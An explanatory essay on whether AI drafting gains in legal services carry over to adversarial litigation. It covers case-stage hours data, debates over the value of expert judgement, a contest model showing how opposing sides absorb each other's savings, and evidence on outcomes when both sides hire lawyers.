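# AI in legal services: the value of expert judgement, and whether drafting gains carry over to adversarial work

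## What lawyers sell, and which parts of it have an opponent

Legal services are the advice, documents and representation that lawyers provide. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now summarise files, look up the law and write first drafts for lawyers. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a Law360 Pulse survey from the summer of 2026 in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms between academic years) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Drafts come faster as a result, but clients rarely want a draft for its own sake, so they do not necessarily get what they want for less money.

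Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, describe a gap between outputs and outcomes. Outputs are what a lawyer produces, such as a contract or a brief (a written argument to a court), while outcomes are what the client wants, such as a resolved dispute or a closed deal. Sometimes a good output brings about the outcome almost by itself, but sometimes the outcome also depends on an opponent who has their own lawyer.

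Legal work is called routine here if its value does not depend on what an opponent does, and adversarial if its value depends on how it compares with an opponent's work. Expert judgement means deciding what to do when the rules and documents do not settle the question, and either kind of work can require it. Most cases involve all three.

### One contract dispute, from first advice to trial

Suppose a bakery pays $600,000 for a packing line. The contract specifies "up to" 120 packs a minute, the salesman promised a flat 120 in his emails, and the line runs at 70. The bakery wants its money back and goes to a lawyer.

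The lawyer reads the contract and the emails, summarises them and looks up which remedies the law allows. This work is routine, and the quality of the summary doesn't depend on what the machine maker does. The lawyer must then advise the bakery whether to sue for breach of contract, add a claim that the salesman misled it, or keep the line and press for a discount from a supplier whose spare parts it will need for years. The documents don't settle that choice, so the lawyer has to use judgement before any opponent has acted.

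If the bakery sues, its lawyer files a complaint. According to the U.S. Courts guide *Civil Cases*, the complaint must describe the harm, explain how the defendant caused it, show that the court has jurisdiction and ask for relief. (A federal court can take this case if the two companies are from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake.) The layout and the paragraph on jurisdiction are routine, but the allegations are less so because the machine maker's lawyer will search them for gaps. That lawyer generally has 21 days to answer and may first ask the judge to dismiss the case, for instance because the alleged facts, even if true, would not amount to a legal claim.

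Such a request is a motion, and arguing motions is adversarial work. Either side may later move for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide without a trial because no dispute of fact requires one and the law clearly favours one side. According to the U.S. Courts guide for journalists, one party typically files the motion, the other responds and the first replies. The judge weighs the briefs against each other, so a brief that would have beaten a careless response may lose to a good one. Some of the work is still routine, such as checking that every cited case exists and is still good law. Deciding whether to file takes judgement, because a weak motion costs money and shows the other side the argument in advance.

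Discovery, which usually comes before summary judgment, is the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents and information, and lawyers question witnesses under oath in depositions. Under Rule 26, *Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, a party may demand anything relevant that isn't protected by a privilege (such as the one for confidential legal advice), so long as the demand is proportional to the needs of the case. Sorting 40,000 emails into relevant, irrelevant and privileged is routine work, but the amount of it depends on the opponent. The machine maker's lawyer largely decided how many emails there would be to sort by choosing how broad to make the request. The bakery's lawyer, as Curl and colleagues point out, has a reason to hand over as little material that helps the other side as possible. Lawyers need judgement to decide which witnesses to question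 and which refusals are worth contesting before the judge.

Meanwhile, the two sides discuss a settlement. The bakery's lawyer has to guess what a jury would award, what the machine maker expects it to award, and how much more delay the client will tolerate. Writing up the agreement is mostly routine, but the settlement amount depends on bargaining and judgement.

If the talks fail, a jury (or a judge, if both sides waive the jury) decides whether the bakery's claim is more likely true than not. Preparing exhibit lists is routine, but cross-examination is adversarial, and the lawyer has seconds to decide whether one more question will help or hurt.

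Precise figures for how the hours fall across these stages do not exist, and a useful baseline is more than a decade old. For the National Center for State Courts, Hannaford-Agor and Waters (2013), in *Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation*, surveyed highly experienced trial lawyers about the time a "typical" case takes. The study's detailed tables, in Caseload Highlights (2013), give the estimates of 88 of them for a contract dispute. These are the median hours for one side:

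| Stage | Senior lawyer | Junior lawyer | Paralegal | All | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First advice, complaint or answer | 10 | 15 | 10 | 35 | 10% |
| Discovery | 27.5 | 40 | 20 | 87.5 | 24% |
| Settlement | 10 | 10 | 4 | 24 | 7% |
| Pretrial motions | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 14% |
| Trial | 62.5 | 47.5 | 32.5 | 142.5 | 39% |
| After the verdict | 10 | 12.5 | 5 | 27.5 | 8% |
| Total | 140 | 145 | 81.5 | 366.5 | |

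The full course of a case costs each side about $91,000, assuming two expert witnesses and the hourly rates these lawyers reported ($290 for a senior lawyer, $185 for a junior one and $100 for a paralegal). The figures are rough. Many of the lawyers found it hard to picture a typical case, and the middle half of their estimates for a contract dispute ranges from under 200 hours to over 600.

Only 0.4% of the civil cases that ended in federal district courts in fiscal 2025 reached trial (1,681 of 407,379), down from 4.3% in 1990, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. For a contract dispute that settles after discovery, the first three rows of the table add up to 146.5 hours, and discovery accounts for 60% of them. The settlement talks that determine the result take only 24 hours. The hours listed on most invoices are therefore a poor guide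 to where judgement matters.

The hours lawyers spend on a lawsuit also depend heavily on the other side. The University of Wisconsin's *Civil Litigation Research Project* (1983), by Trubek, Grossman and colleagues, drew on long interviews with 1,387 lawyers about lawsuits that had ended in 1978. Lawyers spent more hours when more money was at stake, but the other side's actions affected their hours more. The lawyers were recalling cases about three years old, and litigation has changed a good deal since. Still, the finding fits the bakery's case, where much of the bill depends on what the other side's lawyer does.

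### A merger agreement and a will

When one company buys another, the lawyers meet before anything has gone wrong, and both clients want the deal to close. A lawyer who finds a cheaper way to handle a risk helps both of them, and neither loses. *Value Creation by Business Lawyers* (Gilson, 1984) calls business lawyers "transaction cost engineers".

Other clauses do have an opponent, because they move risk from one party to the other. The seller gives warranties, which are guaranteed statements about the company for sale. If a warranty has a knowledge qualifier, the buyer can enforce it only by proving that the seller knew of the violation. A material adverse change clause lets the buyer withdraw if the company suffers serious damage between signing and closing.

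*Lawyer Expertise and Contract Design* (Karsten, Malmendier and Sautner, 2020) looked at who ends up with those risks. It used one large Dutch law firm's files on 151 acquisitions of private companies between 2005 and 2010, and compared the expertise of the lead lawyers on the two sides. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the buyer's lawyer's expertise relative to the seller's raised the likelihood that the buyer got a material adverse change clause by 77%. Absolute expertise had no significant effect when added to the estimate. In the paper's model, this is because an equally expert opposing lawyer neutralises any level of expertise.

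Economists and lawyers say such a service has relative value, meaning that it helps the buyer only to the extent that it is better than the other side's. The Dutch evidence is observational, so the result could arise because strong lawyers attract clients who already have strong bargaining positions. Karsten and colleagues tested for this in several ways, including comparing deals by the same client and using the distance between client and lawyer as a source of variation in expertise, and the result held. They also found no significant relation between relative expertise and several other parts of the contract, including the warranties themselves and the clauses that adjust the price. This suggests that the two sides compete over some clauses of a merger agreement and work together on others.

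A will has no other side at all, at least while its author is alive. Suppose a widow with a house and two grown children wants one. The will is good if it is valid and leaves her property as she wishes, and a neighbour's better will takes nothing away from hers. Curl and colleagues likewise give estate planning as an example of legal work that does not depend on an adversarial process. It can still need judgement. If one of the children is deep in debt, the lawyer has to advise whether to leave that share outright or in a trust, and no form answers that. (Should the other child challenge the will in court one day, the same document would become evidence in an adversarial case.)

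### What clients can judge, and what they pay for

Suppose the bakery settles for $350,000. It will probably never learn whether another lawyer would have got $450,000, or whether its own lawyer's skill affected the result. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot assess its quality even afterwards. Curl and colleagues, citing Hadfield's *The Price of Law* (2000), note that clients rely instead on stand-ins for quality, such as the prestige of a lawyer's law school. A client who wants to know whether a cheaper, AI-assisted brief is as good as a traditional one will face the same difficulty.

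Many lawyers charge by the hour, so their clients pay for time rather than results. At the 2012 rates above, a tool that saves a junior lawyer ten hours of document review takes $1,850 off the bill. The firm loses that revenue unless it raises its rates or finds other work to fill the time. Curl and colleagues think that hourly billing encourages lawyers to fill the time saved. In the older interviews, however, Trubek and colleagues found that lawyers paid by the hour and lawyers paid a share of the winnings seemed to behave much alike, which suggests that billing is not the only thing that drives hours up.

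### What legal AI tools do

A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next, given its training and the request. That text can be plausible but false, and false material that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. The best-known legal example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Hicks reports that by November 2026 a public database listed more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving AI-fabricated material, most of them in cases where people represented themselves.

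Legal publishers have tried to reduce the problem with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software first looks up source documents, such as statutes and past decisions, and the model bases its answer on them. This helps only when the search finds the right documents and the model reads them correctly. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), which tested three such products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, mentions reports that one of them had cited cases decided in 2025, which had not yet begun. Reasoning models, a newer kind of system, are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering, and a product can combine them with retrieval.

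Fake cases are the easiest mistakes to catch, since anyone can look up a case. Hicks also warns about arguments that subtly hurt the client. A brief might cite only real cases, and cite them correctly, but still lose the dispute by conceding the meaning of "up to" in the bakery's contract.

### Two claims that sound alike

People who doubt that AI's gains in drafting carry over to adversarial work may mean that models perform worse at adversarial tasks than at routine ones, or that even perfect performance saves nothing when both sides have it. The bakery's case shows how either claim can be true without the other. Suppose each side spends 20 hours on its summary judgment brief and has an even chance of winning.

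If both sides have a model that can write the brief as well as the best advocate alive, in one hour instead of 20, each lawyer can spend the other 19 hours on further research, extra arguments and answers to whatever the opponent's model might produce. If both do, the chances are still even and each client still pays for 20 hours. The clients save nothing, even though the model is no worse at the adversarial task.

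Suppose a model summarises emails very well but writes poor briefs. It keeps missing the machine maker's best argument, so the lawyer saves one hour out of 20. The judge allows each side ten pages, and working longer than lawyers do now wouldn't improve a brief of that length. This model is worse at adversarial work. But a perfect model would cut each bill to one hour, and both clients would keep the savings, so the second claim is false.

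The two claims need different evidence. Researchers can test the first by giving models and lawyers adversarial tasks and grading the results, though the answer may change with each new generation of models. Testing the second requires data on what clients paid and got in disputes where both sides had AI tools. Better models alone would not make the second claim false.

Relative value alone is also not enough to make the second claim true. If both sides improve equally, neither gains an advantage, but the saving disappears only if the lawyers spend the freed hours on the same matter. Curl and colleagues expect that in litigation they often will. In the Dutch acquisitions, by contrast, Karsten and colleagues estimate that lawyers with more expertise, whose skill counted only relative to the other side's, charged more per hour but negotiated faster, and so generally cost their clients no more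 in total.

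## Two views of what AI does to expert judgement

Clients pay expert lawyers more per hour because few people can do their work. AI makes competent drafts less scarce, but its effect on the value of judgement is disputed. Some economists and lawyers expect judgement to become worth more, because it is the part of the job that people will still do. Others expect it to become worth less, because models will exercise judgement themselves or help less skilled people do the same.

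### The case that judgement becomes worth more

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb made an early form of this argument in Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016). They separate prediction, which uses available information to estimate something unknown, from judgement, which weighs how much the possible results matter. In their medical example, a doctor and patient use judgement when they discuss how the patient feels about a treatment's risks and side effects. Prediction and judgement are complements, meaning that people use them together, so when machines make prediction cheaper, people make more predictions and need more judgement to act on them.

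Suppose a model estimates that the bakery has a 60% chance of winning $500,000 at trial. The claim is then worth $300,000 on average, before costs. The machine maker offers $280,000 to settle. Whether the bakery should accept also depends on how badly it needs the cash and how much it values a supplier of spare parts. If such an estimate cost $50 instead of $5,000, many more businesses with a grievance would order one, and each would then face a similar decision.

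The same distinction also works against lawyers, whose idea of judgement includes guessing what a jury will award. The economists would call that prediction, so by their argument its value falls. Some of the weighing that remains belongs to the client, who knows better than any lawyer how long the bakery can go without the money.

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) divides judgement into two abilities because generative AI does more than predict. One is opportunity judgement, the ability to notice that something could be better. In the paper's simplest model, a worker notices a possible improvement with probability γ, makes it and looks for another, until none comes to mind. If each improvement is worth M net of effort, the whole job is worth γM/(1 − γ) on average. A lawyer who spots the next improvement half the time makes one improvement on average,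 and a lawyer who spots it 80% of the time makes four. If an AI tool doubled the net value of each improvement from $1,000 to $2,000, because testing a new argument took minutes instead of a day, the first lawyer would gain $1,000 on average and the second $4,000.

Payoff judgement is the ability to choose the right action once the situation is known. A tool does not always make this ability more valuable, because people put in less effort when a tool helps them. If a lawyer relies on the tool so heavily that the resulting forecast is worse than the one they used to make alone, payoff judgement becomes less valuable than it was before.

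Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to narrow the gaps between workers at first, while it mainly replaces skill at execution, and to widen them later, as differences in judgement come to matter most. They see hints of both effects in a 2024 experiment by Roldán-Monés, who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a college debate competition. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger ones improved in areas such as credibility and refutation. The experiment did not measure judgement separately, so the evidence is only suggestive.

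Their model also implies that better tools can make full automation less attractive. An automated system uses judgement that its designers fixed in advance, so it finds fewer opportunities than a person who adapts to the case, and small losses compound. With the figures above, a system that finds the next improvement 72% of the time instead of 80% makes 2.6 improvements on average instead of four. But the model assumes that the system never finds more than the person. A system that found the next improvement 85% of the time would average 5.7, and the compounding would favour the machine. Only tests of actual AI systems can show which assumption fits legal work.

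### When one weak step spoils the result

Another argument for judgement is that one weak step can spoil a whole job. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. He traces the idea to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who named his theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In such jobs, the qualities of the steps multiply. Ten steps at 99% of full quality give a result of about 90%, but if one of them drops to 50%, the result drops to about 46%. Similarly, one careless concession can ruin an otherwise strong brief.

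Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that automation frees time for the steps that remain. Suppose a lawyer with a fixed number of hours drafts at 0.8 of full quality and decides strategy at 0.6. Multiplying the two gives a result of 0.48. If a machine takes over the drafting at the same 0.8, and the lawyer spends all the hours on strategy and reaches 0.9, the result rises by half, to 0.72, although the draft is no better. If clients pay for results, the lawyer's income can rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other, the usual indices of "exposure" to AI overstate how much work people will lose, because they add up the risk to a job task by task.

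The lawyer in this example benefits only as long as extra hours still improve the strategy and no machine does the strategy better. Gans and Goldfarb also find that automating one task changes the return to automating others, and that automating several tasks may be profitable only if the firm automates them together. A law firm could therefore leave judgement to its lawyers for years while models steadily improve, then automate a group of tasks at once.

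### Moving up the hierarchy of legal work

Curl and colleagues sort legal work into four levels. The lowest is standard letters and simple contracts. The second is documents that take more skill, such as motions and contract analyses. The third is what they call judgement-based work, which includes running complex trials. The highest is strategic advice, where the lawyer knows an organisation well enough to shape its decisions. For the bakery, the four levels are a letter demanding a refund, the summary judgment brief, the conduct of the trial, and advice on whether to depend on a single equipment supplier.

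As AI takes over the lower levels, they expect demand to grow for lawyers who can turn legal information into strategic advice. They also say that the highest level may not be legal work in the traditional sense. That weakens the case for higher fees, because a lawyer who moves up from drafting leaves a market that only lawyers may serve and competes with accountants, management consultants and the client's own executives, who also advise on suppliers.

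David Wilkins and Anthea Roberts, who lead a research project at Harvard Law School, disagree about how well lawyers can defend their position. In *AI & the Legal Profession*, published by the school's Center on the Legal Profession, Wilkins points to regulation, lawyers' role as gatekeepers and the weight institutions give to an opinion letter, in which a law firm formally states its legal conclusions. He also expects new demand as law reaches into more of business and society. Roberts replies that every profession believed it had such defences, and that AI keeps automating work people thought it could not do.

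Unlike the economists' argument, Wilkins's does not require human judgement to be better than a model's. A bank may insist on a law firm's opinion letter so that it has someone to hold responsible, even if a model could write the same letter. Fees would then stay high because of the lawyer's legal position, and a change in the rules could reduce them without any change in skill.

Roberts and Wilkins also describe good results from AI as the product of four factors, which are the model's capability, the context it receives, the user's skill with AI and the user's expertise in the field. If any of the four is close to zero, so is the result. They consider expertise the scarcest factor, and they warn that firms are destroying its source by automating the document review and research that used to train junior lawyers. Each firm saves money, but all of them are left with fewer new experts. Judgement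 might then gain value simply because fewer people have it.

### What lawyers expect

Surveys suggest that many lawyers expect to move up the hierarchy. Curl and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of nearly 300 chief legal officers, 87% of whom said their role was shifting from limiting legal risk to acting as a strategic business partner. They also cite a 2024 Thomson Reuters survey in which 42% of legal professionals expected to spend more time on judgement-based work over the next five years.

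Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,816 professionals in 62 countries in March and April 2026. Besides lawyers, the respondents worked in tax, audit, accounting, compliance, risk and global trade, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026). Thomson Reuters reports that 48% worried about AI's effect on how people develop independent judgement, and that the legal professionals expected trusted judgement to take nearly two years longer to develop. The company's chief executive, Steve Hasker, writes in the foreword that "the judgment, relationships and accountability remain human, and that won't change". Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers, so it has a commercial interest in reassuring them about this.

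Other surveys suggest that AI will reduce work, at least for junior lawyers. In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Lawyer Survey Report* (2026), 62% of respondents expected AI-driven efficiencies to reduce billable hours. In Law360 Pulse's *The 2026 AI Survey* (2026), both junior and senior lawyers said that AI could replace tasks that juniors usually perform.

These answers concern time, tasks and training, and provide little information about price. Lawyers may be right that they will spend more of the week on judgement but wrong that clients will pay more for it. The expected delay in training is more informative about price because it affects supply. If lawyers need two more years to become trusted advisers, there will be fewer of them for a while, and the existing ones can charge more unless clients find a substitute.

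### The case that judgement loses its scarcity

For a long time judgement was hard to automate because programmers had to specify each step in advance, and nobody could write down the rules for judgement. As Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "we know more than we can tell". Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI has largely removed this obstacle because it learns from examples instead of explicit rules. For example, a senior lawyer may be unable to explain why a certain witness will annoy a jury, but a model could learn to predict this from thousands of trials without an explanation.

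Some lawyers go much further than Autor and Thompson. Curl and colleagues cite two of them. Adam Unikowsky argues that AI can already replace oral argument and law clerks (the lawyers who assist judges), and Richard Susskind predicted in 2025 that AI could replace traditional lawyers by 2035. These are opinions and forecasts, and the case for them depends on how well models perform in tests of advocacy.

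Even where people and machines currently do better together, the partnership may not last. Autor and Thompson recall that in chess and Go, teams of a human and a machine briefly beat either playing alone, but the machines kept improving and the teams became obsolete. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that a step is also more likely to go to AI if the steps next to it already have. In the bakery's case, choosing the lead argument comes between reading the emails and writing the brief. If a model does both of those, the firm may let it choose the argument too.

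Judgement can lose value long before a model matches the best lawyers, if the model brings many more people up to an acceptable standard. In Autor and Thompson's example, if AI can diagnose complex conditions, nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) could do work that only doctors do now. The nurses' pay could then rise while doctors' pay fell. Autor has proposed something similar for other professions. Several US states now license people who are not lawyers to provide some legal services.

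Evidence from earlier automation shows that pay can move in either direction. Computers took over much of the work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but the two groups fared very differently. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, give these estimates for the United States:

| Occupation | Average hourly pay, 1980 to 2018, after inflation | Employment, 1980 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
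| Accounting clerks | $13.07 to $18.17 (up 39%) | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (down about 32%) |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 to $12.43 (down 13%) | 0.54 million to 1.48 million (up 175%) |

Accounting clerks mainly lost their easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so pay rose and employment fell. Employment rose and pay fell for inventory clerks, because they lost their harder tasks, such as computing prices, and more people could do the counting and stocking that remained.

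Autor and Thompson assume that anyone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones, and that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all its remaining tasks. Removing the hardest task therefore lets new people enter the occupation, while removing easy tasks leaves a job that consists mostly of hard ones.

They tested the idea on 303 occupations by comparing the tasks listed for each in 1977 with those listed in 2018. They measured how expert a task is by the wording of its description, assuming that rare, specialised words indicate specialised knowledge. An increase of one standard deviation in the expertise an occupation required went with an 18% rise in wages and, as the theory predicts, a fall in employment.

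The results do not transfer directly to lawyers. They come from decades in which most software followed explicit rules, and most occupations do not have law's entry requirements of a degree and a licence. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge another possible reason for the fall in accounting jobs, which is that clerks became so productive that employers had no use for more of their output. Their model rules this out by assuming that when a service gets cheaper, customers buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

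One finding that does apply to law firms is that the same task can be easy for one occupation and hard for another. Proofreading, for example, is easy for professors but hard for editorial assistants. Similarly, drafting a motion is routine for a partner with 25 years' experience but may be the hardest thing a second-year associate does. A tool that drafts motions could therefore raise the partner's pay and lower the associate's. Autor and Thompson make the same prediction for senior and junior software engineers, although they think the number of junior jobs could grow as people with less technical skill enter the field.

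Autor and Thompson also discuss the loss of training that worries Roberts and Wilkins. They expect that if every firm wants experienced workers and none trains them, other arrangements, such as clerkships and apprenticeships, will provide the training, though that might take years.

The economics of clerks is consistent with both views of judgement. Partners resemble the accounting clerks if AI takes over the drafting and leaves them the strategy, but they resemble the inventory clerks if it also gives good advice on when to settle. So the two views disagree mainly about which tasks AI will take over.

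### Why a larger share does not mean a higher price

Suppose a matter takes 30 hours of drafting and 10 hours of judgement, and AI cuts the drafting to 6 hours. The total falls from 40 hours to 16, so the work goes 2.5 times as fast, and judgement rises from 25% of the time to 62.5%. Even if drafting took no time, the 10 hours of judgement would remain, so the work could never go more than four times as fast. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

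The limit holds only while people still do those 10 hours of judgement, and it gives software companies a reason to reduce them. Once drafting is down to 6 hours, halving it again cuts the total from 16 hours to 13, while halving the judgement instead cuts it to 11.

At a flat $300 an hour, the bill for the matter falls from $12,000 to $4,800. Judgement's share of the bill rises from 25% to 62.5%, even though the client still pays $3,000 for it.

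Whether the price of judgement then changes depends partly on demand. In a hypothetical town, lawyers handle 100 such matters a year, which used to take them 4,000 hours. With AI they take 1,600, which frees 2,400 hours. If no new clients come, lawyers who used to spend their time drafting will look for advisory work and compete for the same 1,000 hours of judgement, so its price will probably fall.

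If the lower price instead attracts 250 matters a year, the lawyers are fully occupied again and spend 2,500 of their 4,000 hours on judgement. That requires clients in the town to spend as much in total as before, about $1.2 million. This is plausible for services that many people now go without, such as advice on a small contract dispute. It is less plausible for mergers, since companies don't decide whether to merge based on legal fees.

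Even then, the price depends on who can supply the extra 1,500 hours. If only a few senior partners have good enough judgement, they can charge more. They cannot if the former drafters, a model or the client's own staff can do it as well. Large clients already have an alternative: Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession reports that 65% of companies' legal departments are actively bringing work in-house. (All these figures also assume that no opponent responds to the faster work by producing more of it.)

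### Observations that would separate the two views

The most direct evidence would be the price of judgement sold on its own, such as a fixed fee for advice on whether to accept a settlement offer. If judgement is becoming scarcer, such fees should rise relative to other prices, even for clients with good AI tools. If it is becoming abundant, they should fall, and clients with the best tools should be the first to stop paying them.

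Average hourly rates are much less reliable. In the contract dispute from the National Center for State Courts survey, the senior lawyer works 140 hours at $290 and the junior lawyer works 145 hours at $185, so the average is $237. If AI halves the junior lawyer's hours, the average rises to $254, although neither lawyer has raised their rate. A firm could report the increase as growing demand for expertise when it has only sold less drafting.

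Pay and employment are more informative together than apart. On Autor and Thompson's account, higher pay for fewer lawyers would suggest that AI is removing the easier tasks, while lower pay and an influx of less qualified providers would suggest that it is removing the harder ones. If both pay and employment fall, the most likely explanation is that clients need less legal work. Any analysis of law firms' fees and hiring therefore has to separate junior from senior lawyers.

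Where only lawyers may give legal advice, licensing can keep fees high even if AI has made legal expertise less scarce and a paralegal using a model would advise just as well. Comparing fees in states that let other providers give legal advice with fees in states that don't would help show how much of the price comes from skill and how much from licensing.

Researchers could also test judgement itself. They could take the files of past disputes, cut each one off at the point where the client had to choose, and ask experienced lawyers and novices to decide, both with and without a model. The model would also decide alone. Experienced lawyers would then grade the decisions and the reasons for them without knowing the source of each answer. The graders might share the profession's habits, but comparing the answers with the real outcome would not solve that, because nobody knows how the other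 choice would have turned out.

Researchers would have to repeat such tests with successive models, since Agrawal and colleagues predict that novices will catch up at first even if judgement later becomes more valuable. If the gap between novices and experts using the same model starts to widen, judgement is gaining value. If it keeps shrinking, clients have less and less reason to pay extra for an expert. If the model alone decides as well as an expert using it, the client gains nothing from the expert's judgement, although a court or a bank may still want a lawyer's signature.

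## The argument that opponents absorb each other's savings

Curl and colleagues expect lawyers in adversarial work to spend much of the time AI saves them on the same dispute, because opposing lawyers have the same tools and the same reasons to use them. They write that "the competitive equilibrium simply shifts upward," meaning that both sides do more work and their chances end up where they started. Neither lawyer can return to the old amount of work without putting the client at a disadvantage.

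Legal work can also benefit a client without persuading anyone. Curl and colleagues cite a basic premise of litigation economics that, other things being equal, the side facing higher costs settles on worse terms. A lawyer who can produce motions and document requests cheaply may therefore gain by sending weak ones, because the other side has to pay to answer them.

Curl and colleagues accept that the extra work might help courts reach the right answer, but they are unsure that this benefit outweighs the burden, which includes the time judges spend reading it all. They add that if AI ever made legal work almost free, the bottleneck would be the time judges need to decide cases and clients need to understand what they are signing.

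The argument applies less to contract negotiations, which its authors consider less adversarial than lawsuits, and not at all to work without an opponent, such as drafting wills. They also describe what happens by default, so different court rules could change the result.

### A contest over $100,000

The contest model, a simple game in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total work, makes the argument exact. Two sides fight over a stake V. One produces x pages of legal work and the other y pages, and every page costs c. The first side wins with probability x/(x + y), so its expected gain after costs is

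V·x/(x + y) − c·x

Each side adds pages until the next one costs as much as it adds to that side's expected winnings. For the side producing x pages, this happens when V·y/(x + y)² = c. The other side faces the same condition with x and y swapped, so both produce the same number of pages. Setting y equal to x gives x = V/(4c). Each side therefore spends c times V/(4c), which is V/4 regardless of the cost of a page.

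When $100,000 is at stake and a page costs $100, each side produces 250 pages and spends $25,000. If AI cuts the cost of a page to $50, each side produces 500 pages and still spends $25,000. Each side has an even chance of winning in both cases, and the two clients together pay their lawyers half the amount in dispute.

If only one side's cost per page falls to $50, that side produces about 444 pages to the other's 222 and wins two times out of three. Each side spends about $22,200. After costs, the side with AI can expect about $44,400 and the other about $11,100, compared with $25,000 each before. The first side to adopt the tool gains about $19,400, and the second can recover about $13,900 by adopting it too. If the tool costs $5,000 per case, both sides will buy it and end up $5,000 worse off than if it did not exist.

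The savings vanish completely only because the amount of work doubles when its cost halves. If each side instead went from 250 pages to 375, its client would pay $18,750, a quarter less than before. The argument therefore depends on how much more lawyers produce when the work costs less, and it can be partly true.

The argument also applies to savings on administration, although Curl and colleagues don't extend it that far. They suggest that AI could make small law firms cheaper by handling administration, and cite a 2017 survey by the software company Clio in which lawyers did only 2.3 hours of billable work in an eight-hour day. Less administration makes an hour of a lawyer's time cheaper, but in the contest model opponents absorb cheaper hours just as they absorb cheaper drafts. Clients would keep that saving mainly on routine work.

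### What the simple model leaves out

The model fixes how much the result depends on effort. A more general version raises each side's pages to a power r, so that the first side wins with probability xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ). Each side then spends rV/4. For the same $100,000:

| r | Chance of winning with twice the opponent's pages | Spending by each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | $12,500 |
| 1 | 67% | $25,000 |
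| 2 | 80% | $50,000 |

Making pages cheaper to produce changes none of these figures, but changing r does. If judges start to skim because every filing is long and polished, extra work matters less and spending falls. If AI instead makes extra work more likely to uncover a decisive email, that work matters more, and clients could pay more than they did before AI.

The model also puts no ceiling on useful work. Against an opponent with 250 pages, going from 250 to 500 raises the chance of winning from 50% to 67%, and going to 750 raises it only to 75%. But if both sides double their output, either would gain as much as before by doubling again while the other did not. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that real judges have limited time and that real legal questions support a limited number of arguments. If nothing beyond 250 pages affected the result (a court's page limit can have this effect),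 halving the cost of a page would halve each bill to $12,500, and the clients would keep all of the savings.

The model also leaves out the merits, since two sides with equal output have equal chances whoever is right. Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced and counts for as much as 100 pages on each side before the lawyers begin. At $100 a page, each side then adds 150 pages and spends $15,000. At $50 a page, each adds 400 pages and spends $20,000. Cheaper work now raises spending, because outweighing the evidence with argument becomes worthwhile. Adding the merits to the model therefore does not necessarily make its conclusion more hopeful.

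The model does not directly cover settlement, which is how most cases end. An even fight leaves each side with $25,000, so both sides gain from any settlement that gives each of them more than that. When only one side has AI, that side will refuse anything below about $44,400 and may get as much as $88,900. AI can therefore move money from one client to the other even if the case settles before either lawyer writes the extra pages.

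Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, argues that cheaper litigation makes people less willing to settle. Suppose the bakery expects to win $60,000 at trial and the machine maker expects to lose $45,000. If a trial would cost them $20,000 in total, settling saves more than the $15,000 gap between their forecasts, so they can agree on a figure. If it would cost only $10,000, they can't. Thompson's effect requires a given lawsuit to become cheaper, which doesn't happen in the contest model, so this worry and the one about absorbed savings partly exclude each other.

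Finally, some people never bring their cases because starting one costs too much. If opening a case costs $5,000 and an even fight then leaves the claimant with a quarter of the stake, only claims above $20,000 are worth bringing. If opening a case costs $1,000, the threshold falls to $4,000. The added cases would raise total spending on disputes even if no existing case became more expensive, and many of the new claimants would be better off. Curl and colleagues cite a very rough estimate by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold.

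### When both sides hired lawyers

AI is not the first advantage in disputes that one side could buy and the other could copy. In New Jersey, towns and their police and fire unions could take wage disputes to arbitration with or without a lawyer. Each side named a pay rise, and the arbitrator had to choose one of the two figures. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, collected 814 of these disputes from 1978 to 1995 and compared the results with three studies of other disputes:

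| Dispute | Result measured | Neither side has a lawyer | Only the union, plaintiff or mother has one | Only the employer, defendant or father has one | Both have one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey wage disputes | Union wins | 59% | 81% | 29% | 55% |
| Grievances over dismissals | Union wins | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Civil claims in Pittsburgh | Share of claim awarded | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
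| Child custody in California | Mother gets physical custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

In the first three rows, outcomes when both sides had a lawyer were not statistically significantly different from outcomes when neither did. Having a lawyer helped a great deal when the opponent had none, but when both sides had one, the effects roughly cancelled out.

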